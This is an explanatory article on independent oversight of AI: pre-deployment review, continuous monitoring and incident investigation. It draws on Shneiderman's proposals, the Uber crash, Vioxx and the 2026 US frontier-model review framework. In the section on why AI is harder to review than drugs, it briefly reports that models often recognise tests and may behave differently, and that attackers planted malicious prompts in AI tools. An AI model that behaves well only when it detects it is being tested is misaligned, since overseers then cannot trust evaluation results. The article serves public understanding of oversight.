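# Three forms of independent oversight for AI systems: review before deployment, continuous monitoring and investigation after incidents

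## Where the three forms come from and what they mean

Independent oversight of artificial intelligence means that people outside a developer's control check its systems or conduct, with enough access to reach their own conclusions. A developer here is a company that trains models, not one that only uses them. Outsiders can check before a system goes into use, while the developer builds and runs it, or after something has gone wrong. Other industries had all three arrangements long before anyone proposed them for software. Planning boards examine drawings before building starts, supervisors watch large banks all year, and investigators reconstruct air crashes. In 2016, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, combined the three into a scheme for overseeing algorithms.

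The timing of oversight matters a good deal. In March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

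Before the tests began, an outside reviewer with the design documents could have asked how Uber's software handled people crossing away from a crosswalk, since the design made no allowance for them. During the tests, an outside inspector could have asked how often managers checked on their drivers, which the NTSB found they rarely did. No outsider did either job, and the outside examination came only after Herzberg's death. Mind Matters (2019), a technology news site, reported that neither the states nor the federal regulator of vehicle safety demanded even minimal evidence of safety beyond what companies volunteered. That is too sweeping for California, which already issued testing permits, but it fits Arizona, whose weak oversight of testing the NTSB listed among the factors in the crash. An NTSB board member complained that "they've put technology advancement here before saving lives."

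### The scheme of 2016

Shneiderman made his argument in an opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 29 November 2016, more than a year before the Uber crash. He wrote about the danger of "faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms" in many kinds of software, much of it simpler than today's AI. Algorithms already set stock prices, flew aircraft on autopilot and calculated insurance risks, and when they failed, the cause could be very hard to find. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* (2017) gave the stock market "flash crashes" and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as examples.

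The proposal rests on Shneiderman's view that all responsibility for a computer lies with the people who design, sell and operate it. He said so in a 2017 radio interview, Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, where he called a computer no more intelligent than a wooden pencil. He complained that most software contracts contain "hold harmless" terms that free the developer from liability, and that algorithms had no standard way to log their own use, as a flight recorder logs a flight. He proposed outside oversight because nobody had to answer for failures, which often could not be reconstructed. A reader can accept that remedy without agreeing that computers are no more intelligent than pencils.

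Shneiderman's "planning oversight" is pre-deployment review, in which outsiders examine a plan or a finished system before anyone puts it to use. Its models are zoning boards, planning commissions and environmental impact statements, the documents in which US federal agencies must set out the likely effects of a major project before they approve it. On Science Friday, he extended the building analogy to finished houses. A board reviews the plans for a house, and once it is built, an inspector checks it and issues a certificate of occupancy. Both checks rely on a building code that people took years to agree on, and Shneiderman expected comparable rules for software to take a decade or more. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) also drew partly on environmental policy in proposing assessments for the algorithms that public agencies use.

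Continuous monitoring is repeated or permanent outside inspection of a developer and its systems while they operate. Shneiderman's two examples were the inspection of drug factories and the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks. The first is easy to misread because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs before sale as well as inspecting the plants that make them, and Shneiderman meant only the inspections. *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Andrew Tutt, drew on the approval role and proposed that companies should not distribute or sell certain classes of new algorithm until an agency had approved them. Quartz blurred Shneiderman's scheme in a different way by listing bank regulators, transport watchdogs and drug licensing bodies together as organisations that report on failures.

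A rule that requires approval before distribution or sale would not, by itself, have covered the car that killed Herzberg, because Uber was still testing it. An inspector with access to the test programme could have examined the car.

The remaining form, "retrospective analysis of disasters", is post-incident investigation, in which outsiders reconstruct a failure to find its causes and recommend changes. The model is the NTSB, whose position in government Shneiderman admired. He explained on Science Friday that Congress made it independent and funds it separately because it often has to investigate the work of other agencies. It also has no power to regulate, a point he made to a caller who preferred professional standards to a regulatory commission. He conceded that planning oversight comes close to regulation, but said a body like the NTSB could be valuable for its investigations alone.

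He used airbags to show why such learning is useful. By his figures, they save about 2,500 lives a year, but early designs killed about 100 children and others a year. Better designs followed, but only after those deaths, which is a drawback of learning this way.

### From a scheme to a safety board

On 30 May 2017 Shneiderman presented the idea at the Alan Turing Institute in London and called for a National Algorithm Safety Board. His slides, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), pair continuous monitoring with the Federal Reserve, and retrospective analysis with an NTSB message of July 2013. They also list kinds of oversight that already existed elsewhere: corporate audit committees, the external audits that the Securities and Exchange Commission requires, university accreditation, zoning boards and half a dozen federal agencies. The slides also raise the questions of how independent the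 overseers should be, whether they should have subpoena power (the legal power to compel testimony and documents), and whether anyone should have to follow their recommendations. Shneiderman raised the same questions on the radio and left the last one unanswered.

By 2019 he was less sure that the board should copy the NTSB. He told GeekWire that it might be a "SWAT team" of people who understand algorithms. He was more certain that any investigator would need an audit trail, "a flight data recorder for every algorithm".

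Shneiderman's 2016 piece sorts oversight by when it happens, while his *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sorts it by who does it. Engineering teams make systems reliable through testing and audit trails; managers make organisations safe through open reporting and internal review boards; independent structures give outsiders grounds for trust. He counts regulators, accounting firms, insurers, professional bodies and certifying organisations among these structures. He also includes "companies with proven capacity to build, operate, and maintain technology", which is somewhat odd because such companies are not independent of their own products. His *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, from October 2020, divides fifteen recommendations more neatly, with five each for the team, the organisation and the industry. Only the industry recommendations count as independent oversight.

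Later work kept the sorting by time. In 2021 Shneiderman was second author of a proposal for independent audits. According to *How Can We Make AI Safe?*, from UMIACS, his institute at Maryland, the proposal combined risk assessments made in advance, audit trails for forensic work after a failure, and enforcement of safety requirements across operating environments. His 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, includes all three forms and calls for rigorous reporting of near misses, according to Baecker's review (2022). CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, an entry in a catalogue of AI governance practices from Australia's national science agency, defines independent oversight by the same activities: planning review, continuous monitoring, and analysis of failures or near misses.

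The best-known version of the proposal is probably the most tentative. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (March 2023), Shneiderman cited the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and asked whether such a board could do for algorithms what the NTSB has done for aviation. He also asked whether the FDA, the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Federal Communications Commission could do the work instead, and whether accounting firms and insurers could help.

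Across these seven years, the case rests on analogy. Shneiderman points to industries that became safer under outside scrutiny and infers that software would too. No trial of the scheme existed for him to cite. The analogy is also weaker for some systems than for others. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) notes that sectors running safety-critical systems already have their own risk standards and regulatory models, and in the United States often an independent safety regulator. Those arrangements cover software in an aircraft or a pacemaker. A general-purpose model that writes code and answers medical questions belongs to no single sector, so there may be no existing standards to inspect it against.

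### Terms and recurring names

The scheme dates from a time when people typically worried about scoring formulas or autopilots, so applying it to AI in late 2026 requires some newer terms.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many now work as agents, which means they don't only answer questions but also take actions with tools such as a browser or a command line. Internal use means that a developer runs a model itself, in tests or in staff work, before any public release or without one. As with Uber's test car, a system in internal use can do harm outside the company while the company still regards it as unfinished, so "before release" and "before deployment" can be different dates.

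Reviewers work largely from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They may also read a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Monitors and investigators can draw on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it nearly did. Investigators of both look for root causes, which are conditions far back in the causal chain that, if removed, would prevent the failure from recurring. In Herzberg's case, the distracted driver was the nearest cause, and Uber's weak assessment of risks was further back in the chain.

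Four organisations do much of the outside checking of frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, is the government's testing body for advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests frontier models and studies how to make them safer. METR is a nonprofit in California that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks and examines developers' safety measures. Redwood Research, also a Californian nonprofit, studies how to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are trying to.

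### How the forms differ

| Form | When it acts | What it looks at | What it can change | What harm it must tolerate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment review | Before a system goes into use | Plans, risk assessments, evaluations of the finished system | Whether the system goes into use, when, and with which safeguards | None, provided that reviewers foresee the fault |
| Continuous monitoring | During development and use | Logs, working practices, changes to the system, early signs of trouble | The running system and the developer's habits | Whatever happens between the start of a fault and its discovery |
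| Post-incident investigation | After an incident or near miss | Records, the failed system, testimony, earlier decisions | Later systems, industry standards, the law | At least one failure, or a near miss if people report it |

The earlier outsiders act, the less evidence they have about how a system fails. Reviewers can stop a system before it hurts anyone, but they have to imagine how it will fail. Investigators know that it failed and roughly how, so they can work backwards to the cause. This is a great advantage in aviation, where a crash is terrible but the harm is limited and the lessons can make later flights safer, but it helps much less where a single failure could be very large or irreversible. Monitoring falls between the two and is the only form that follows a system as it changes, though it needs staff and access for as long as the system runs.

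The Uber case suggests that one form of oversight can lead to another. After its post-incident investigation, the NTSB recommended a form of pre-deployment review, in which federal regulators would require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing automated cars on public roads.

### Internal audit and human operators

Two other activities go by similar names. The first is a company's checking of itself. Internal audit teams and safety boards may be skilled, and they often see more than any outsider, but their members answer to the company's management. Shneiderman's fifteen recommendations accordingly place internal review boards under the organisation's safety culture. Directors are also a doubtful substitute for outsiders. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites Cullen and Brennan, who separated control, monitoring and oversight as tasks of a company board and showed that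 a board cannot accomplish all three. Bringing in outsiders does not guarantee good oversight either. CSIRO warns that an oversight body with conflicts of interest may miss or misidentify problems, and that qualified experts are hard to find.

In law, "human oversight" usually means a person supervising a system's outputs as it works, rather than any of the three forms of independent oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, explains that the overseer should understand the system's limits and be able to disregard, override or interrupt it. A doctor who rejects a program's diagnosis exercises this kind of oversight. The doctor need not be independent of anybody, and sees one output at a time without seeing how the developer built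 or tested the program.

Such supervision fails in familiar ways. People come to trust a machine that is usually right, which researchers call automation bias, and may merely confirm its output. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* adds that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Uber's test car had such an overseer, who sat behind the wheel and could brake, but nobody outside Uber had the job of finding out whether that arrangement worked.

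## What a review before deployment can and cannot establish

An outside reviewer of Uber's test programme would have started with documents. In most industries that review products before use, the applicant files roughly the same set. The first is a plan or description of the product, with a statement of its intended use that covers who will use it, for what, and under what conditions. A hazard analysis lists the ways the product could hurt somebody, how likely and serious each is, and what the applicant has done about it. The applicant also files test results and, in some industries, a safety case that connects them to the claim that the product is safe enough. All of this evidence concerns the stated use, so it is weaker if the statement of use is vague.

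The reviewers look for hazards missing from the list and check whether the tests resembled the intended use. They may rerun the applicant's analysis, run tests of their own or consult outside experts, as the FDA did when it took the painkiller Vioxx to an advisory committee in April 1999. They can also ask whether an unsafe product would have produced much the same results, in which case the tests have established very little.

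The reviewers can then approve the product, approve it with conditions, or refuse. A refusal is often not final. When the FDA refuses a drug, it tells the company which specific deficiencies it found and may recommend fixes (*Complete Response Letters*, the FDA's public database of refusals). *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 applications for new active ingredients from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt and another 71 later, after a median delay of 435 days. Many applications failed because the evidence was too poor to judge the drug, not because the drug had performed badly. In eleven cases, the company had studied people unlike those who were likely to take the drug.

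Regulators usually approve drugs with conditions, and in doing so they concede that their review left questions open. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 97 of 110 products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012 carried at least one requirement for further work after approval. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, found that extra safety monitoring was planned for 410 of the 498 new medicines approved in the European Union between 2011 and 2023.

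An approval covers only the product and the use that the reviewers examined. A company that wants to sell a drug for another disease has to apply again. The FDA, for example, approved Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis only in 2002, based on separate trials. This suits products that rarely change. For those that change often, US law has since 2022 let makers of medical devices file a plan of future modifications, and changes within a plan the FDA has accepted need no new application.

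### Planning boards, impact statements and drug approval

A planning board checks a project's plans against a zoning code. It can generally reject a project that breaks the code, or require changes, but it has little basis for rejecting one that complies. Software has no such code yet, so a similar board reviewing algorithms before deployment would have to write its rules while applying them.

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires an agency to prepare an environmental impact statement that studies a project's effects and the alternatives to it, but the law doesn't dictate what the agency decides. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency can document serious damage and go ahead anyway. The requirement still has some force, because opponents can sue over a careless study and officials who have to write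 down the alternatives sometimes choose one. But the agency that wants the project is often responsible for the statement too, so this is a fairly weak form of independent oversight.

Algorithmic impact assessments apply the same idea to software at the planning stage. One contribution to *Maintaining Control Over AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes them as formal reviews that organisations conduct before deploying systems in areas such as hiring, education and public services, and recommends public reporting so that outsiders can make their own assessments. Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete one before putting an automated decision system into service. The department answers a questionnaire that gives the system an impact level from one to four, and higher levels bring stricter duties. Because the department fills in the questionnaire itself,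 the assessment has the same weakness as an agency's study of its own project.

Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the maker, who must supply substantial evidence that the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. A project reviewed through an impact statement can proceed even when its effects are equally unclear. For a new technology, this difference probably matters more than any procedural detail, because the evidence is usually unclear.

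Several prominent people have wanted something like drug approval for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how such a scheme might work, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of the research organisation RAND, Jason Matheny, who both told the US Senate that they supported licensing. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences that would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The regulator they proposed could also have audited companies seeking a licence.

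### Reviewing a plan and reviewing a finished model

For a frontier model, a review of the plan would take place before training. Reviewers could ask what data the developer will use, who will have access to the model, how the developer will protect it from theft, and which test results would make the developer stop. The plan is still easy to change at this point, but reviewers have no model to test, and the developer's forecast of what the model will be able to do may be wrong.

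Reviewers can test a finished model, but by then the developer has spent money that it wants to recover. Bruce Psaty (2004), an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, described a similar pressure in Senate testimony about the drug Vioxx. He said that its maker, Merck, had invested so much that it faced "an almost insurmountable conflict of interest" in judging whether to withdraw the drug, and he wanted independent reviewers to make such decisions. A fault found this late can also be hard to fix. If it comes from how the developer trained the model, the remedy may be to retrain it, and both the developer and the reviewers have reason to settle for a filter or a warning.

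*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) also distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence is closer to licensing in other risky industries, but it leaves two gaps. Somebody may steal or leak the model before release. Or the developer may never intend to release it, and instead use it to produce intellectual property to sell in other forms, in which case a reviewer who waits for release would never see the model.

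### What clean tests establish

If reviewers run *n* independent tests of a system and see no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

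A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.03%. If people use it 100 million times a day, that is up to 30,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, reviewers would need to run 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of public use.

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that regulators also want companies to use the rule for side effects found only after a drug went on sale, and that this can make those effects look more common than they are.

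Drug regulators knowingly rely on data from small numbers of people. The main international guideline, the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. It anticipates about 1,500 people in the trials, with at least 100 taking the drug for a year. If none of those 100 suffers a serious side effect, the yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

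Actual trials are often smaller. In the European approvals that Bouwman and colleagues examined, the median number of people studied was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for those for rare diseases. A side effect that never appeared in trials of those sizes could still affect about one person in 600 or one in 110, respectively. The median across all medicines was about 1,900 in 2011 and generally below 900 from 2017 onwards.

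The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another, and that testers notice failures. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one independent test than to ten thousand. For any report of "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the investigators studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked, but the *n* in the formula counts only the patients.

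Some harms are also hard to recognise as failures of the product. Heart attacks happen to people who take no painkillers, so investigators can learn little from a few heart attacks in a painkiller trial until they compare the number with another group's. The rule of three does not help here, and the trial's size and length matter even more.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. The drug relieved pain about as well as older drugs and was expected to cause fewer stomach ulcers. By Psaty's account, the file described 58 studies with 5,771 patients, of whom 3,629 took Vioxx. About 750 of those 3,629 had taken one of the two lower doses for more than a year, well above the number recommended in the international guideline.

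The data were still too limited to settle whether Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a cardiovascular event, against 1 of 412 on placebo. The rate was three times as high on Vioxx, but the difference could easily have been chance because the placebo group had only one event. The FDA's medical officer wrote before approval that nobody could answer the question with complete certainty and that "a larger database will be needed". Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, gave the Senate a more reassuring account, saying that a database of about 5,000 patients on Vioxx "did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke." Both accounts may be literally accurate, since a small study can fail to show a risk that exists.

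Larger trials provided the answer. VIGOR, which Merck started in January 1999 and which had results by that December, compared a high dose of Vioxx with the painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 patients. The Vioxx group had fewer stomach problems, but its heart attack rate was five times as high (0.74 against 0.15 per 100 patient-years). Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the comparison group from heart attacks, but Psaty thought this highly unlikely given the size of the difference.

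A later trial, APPROVe, compared a lower dose of Vioxx with placebo, so that explanation could not apply. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported 46 thrombotic events, mostly heart attacks and strokes, among 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 among 1,299 on placebo. Allowing for time in the trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx as on placebo. The gap became apparent only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

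*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib by then. It estimates that the drug may have caused 1.3 million additional cardiovascular events worldwide, but this figure seems to apply the excess in a long trial to everyone who used the drug, including people who took it for a few weeks. Psaty spoke of tens of thousands. The paper's analysis of British medical records is more reliable, and it found that one method could have detected the harm within two years of launch.

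A review before approval might have caught this. Merck's scientists knew by April 1998 that drugs of this kind suppress a substance that helps prevent clots. The FDA's reviewers had identified the right question, but the agency approved Vioxx before anyone had answered it. The guideline called for larger or longer trials where a drug's known properties or an early serious event gave cause for concern, and Vioxx arguably met both conditions. Psaty thought the FDA might not have approved the drug without further studies if it had seen the VIGOR results seven months earlier.

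The trials also left out many of the people most at risk. Several excluded patients taking aspirin, which people often take because of heart disease, but in one study 42% of actual Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease. Outside the trials, naproxen users had about eight times as many heart attacks as the naproxen group in VIGOR.

### Why AI is harder to review than a drug

Tests of AI systems are faster and cheaper than drug trials. A developer can run a million tests on identical copies of a model in the time it takes to recruit a few patients. So for AI, running too few tests is often a smaller problem than running tests that don't measure the right thing.

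A model's abilities show up in a test only if the tester draws them out, a process evaluators call elicitation. A model may fail a task because it cannot do it, or because the tester wrote a poor prompt, gave it too little time or left out a tool it needed. Users who try for months may later succeed where the reviewers gave up after a week. When elicitation is weak, failing to find an ability is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

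Good behaviour in a test may also not carry over to real use if the model recognises the test. In 2025, evaluators reported that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, sometimes remarking on it in their chain of thought, and by 2026 they described this as more common. The rule of three assumes that tests are a fair sample of use, and running more tests of a kind the model recognises will not make the sample fair.

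Developers know which scores people watch. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which companies adjust their investments in response to published tests. Withholding the details of the tests narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. A simulation with hand-set parameters is weak evidence about real companies, but it suggests that secrecy alone will not keep test scores reliable.

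A review before deployment assesses one version of a model in a particular setup, and both can change after release. Developers update models, and even an unchanged model can become more dangerous, for instance when somebody connects it to a browser or lets it work unattended for longer. Requiring a new review for every change would overwhelm the reviewers, but reviewing only new models would miss much of the risk. The device makers' method of clearing planned changes in advance could help with routine updates, but it depends on knowing what a change will do.

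The statement of intended use is another weak point. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its users differ from one another more than patients with one disease do. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers evaluate models as if every user were a typical adult, and so miss harms to children and old people. Eleven drug applications failed because of the same fault. Williams and Scurrell add that some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up over months of conversation and cannot appear in a short test. Other harms come from outsiders, and they cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers planted malicious prompts in AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025.

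Finally, the testing itself can do harm. An agent with a working internet connection can damage systems whose owners know nothing of the test, whereas the harm in a drug trial usually stops with a patient who agreed to take the risk. To prevent such damage, reviewers have to examine the developer's precautions before the tests begin, even if no release is planned.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

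A regulator can err by approving something dangerous or by holding back something useful. Serious debate over the second error began in the 1970s, after Congress tightened US drug law in 1962. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared new medicines in Britain and the United States and found that many had reached British patients years earlier, a difference that became known as the "drug lag". The economist Sam Peltzman argued that the stricter law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without a matching gain in quality. Critics of the FDA also argued that officials have reason to be too cautious, because people injured by a bad drug can testify before Congress, while those who died waiting for a good one usually never learned that it could have helped them.

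The best example in favour of review before deployment is thalidomide. From 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked its US distributor for better evidence, and the drug was still awaiting approval when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. It had harmed thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. Kelsey was first concerned about gaps in the data and possible nerve damage, so her insistence on evidence protected people from a harm she had not been looking for. Her insistence worked partly because other countries had used the drug first. When an AI system is released everywhere on the same day, regulators cannot learn from earlier use in other countries.

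Since then the lag has largely reversed, at least by one measure. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that 74% of the new drugs approved in the United States in 2013 had not yet been approved anywhere else. For 2025 it put the share at half, and reported that the FDA had met its own review deadlines 96% of the time. These figures weaken the claim that a strict regulator must be slow, but they do not show that the remaining delay is justified. A comparison between countries also leaves out drugs that companies never develop because approval is too expensive.

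Faster approval also has risks. The FDA can give some drugs accelerated approval on early evidence, and it did so for 52 new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2020. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 36 of them later needed a safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. For someone with advanced cancer, earlier access may well be worth the risk. Safety problems can also emerge after ordinary approval. About a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later required significant safety action, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*.

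For AI, the case against delay is in some ways stronger than for drugs. New models replace old ones within months, so a wait of 435 days, which is ordinary for a drug that fails its first review, could outlast a model's useful life. A slow review also delays the benefits and may favour competitors in countries without one. But the cancer comparison supports speed only where the people who take the risk also stand to gain. If a stranger uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital is harmed without having agreed to accept that risk in return for the model's benefits.

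### When review before release is worth the delay

The decision whether to wait for evidence before releasing a model should depend heavily on how easily the developer can undo the release. If a chatbot gives clumsy tax advice, the company that hosts it can correct it the same day, and months of prior review would probably cost more than the fault. But a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. Nor can it recall a stolen model or dangerous instructions that a model has already given out. Waiting for evidence makes most sense in these cases.

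A review before deployment helps only if reviewers know what to look for and can test for it. Whether a model can find flaws in software is a fairly good subject for a review, because testers can give the model software with known flaws and count how many it finds, though weak elicitation can still mislead them. Emotional dependence is a poor subject, for the reasons Williams and Scurrell give. Tests can omit even a harm that somebody has foreseen. Merck's scientists had suspected a difference in heart disease as early as 1996, yet the VIGOR trial began without cardiovascular events among its safety outcomes.

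The reviewer also needs the power to refuse approval and to enforce any conditions it sets. The FDA asked Merck to add the VIGOR trial's findings to the Vioxx label, but the new label came out in April 2002, more than a year after the FDA publicly reviewed the results in February 2001. David Graham, an FDA scientist who thought the agency should have banned the high dose, told the Senate that the change had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed that dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety changes to labels.

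Reviewers of AI have often had less power than the FDA had over Vioxx. Williams and Scurrell report that in mid-2026 frontier models proved able to find large numbers of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that a rapid cycle of deployment, suspension and redeployment followed. No independent evaluator could contest those decisions.

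## How frontier models are reviewed before release today

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to show a frontier model to outsiders before releasing it. Developers give government testers access by agreement, and most of the large Western developers have signed a European Union (EU) code that calls for outside evaluators. The developer normally decides whether to release a model. The main exception came in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdraw two models it had already released.

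These are the main arrangements as of December 2026:

| Arrangement | Who examines the model | What they look for | Time | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | Officials from several agencies | Skill at attacking and defending computers | Up to 30 days | None under the order |
| CAISI and UK AI Security Institute testing | The institutes' own staff | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Whatever the developer agrees to | None |
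| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators whom the developer appoints | Large-scale ("systemic") risks | Adequate for the tests | None for the evaluators; the European Commission can act against a model on the market |
| OpenAI's internal gates | OpenAI's staff | Failures to meet the company's own standards | OpenAI decides | Full |

### The US framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several departments to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The 30-day window comes before the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release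 may come later, although news reports often describe the window as the 30 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offers a week of access still complies with the order.

Only "covered frontier models" qualify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models those are, after consulting other officials and using a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". Under that wording, a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says risks could be missed if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, adds that the government could widen or narrow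 the scope without telling the public.

The reviewers cannot block a model's release. The order rules out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it sets no consequence for a bad result.

*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reported that an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. The next day, executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia went to the White House to hear about it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with that meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though her source said nobody had clearly defined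 either condition. Officials reportedly want the models they review to be as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's employees have limited use of it.

If the reports are accurate, that last provision is unusual because it restricts internal use, which a review tied to release normally doesn't cover. But it would apply only during the window, and staff could have been using the model for months by the time it was close to launch.

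The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the companies they were considering extending it to these models. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. It makes more practical sense, since many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that would have little reason to volunteer.

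CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. The government agreed in September to produce documents but then declined to, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official index, which lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July.

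The index shows that the process is in use. Twenty-eight of the records are messages to AI developers, from 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government's reasons for secrecy are less clear. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), an official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified. Yet in October the government invoked the exemption for classified national security information, among other grounds. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on those grounds by early November.

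Export controls also give the government a much stronger power than the order does. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent Anthropic a directive, and within 90 minutes the company had suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, which is a party to a lawsuit, alleges that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The Congressional Research Service also records that the administration required a suspension. Mythos 5 returned first, for a limited set of trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

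Other developers cooperated that summer. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Both companies might have cooperated anyway, but seeing a competitor lose two products in an afternoon gives a company a strong reason to volunteer. Davis Wright Tremaine had already asked whether the government would use its early access to impose "soft mandates".

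### Testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

The two government institutes have tested frontier models since 2024, when both were still called AI Safety Institutes. In April of that year, the US and UK governments agreed to work together on testing, and in August the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the results and did not include every frontier developer. The UK institute also relies on developers' consent. Neither institute has a legal right to a minimum period of access or the power to delay a release.

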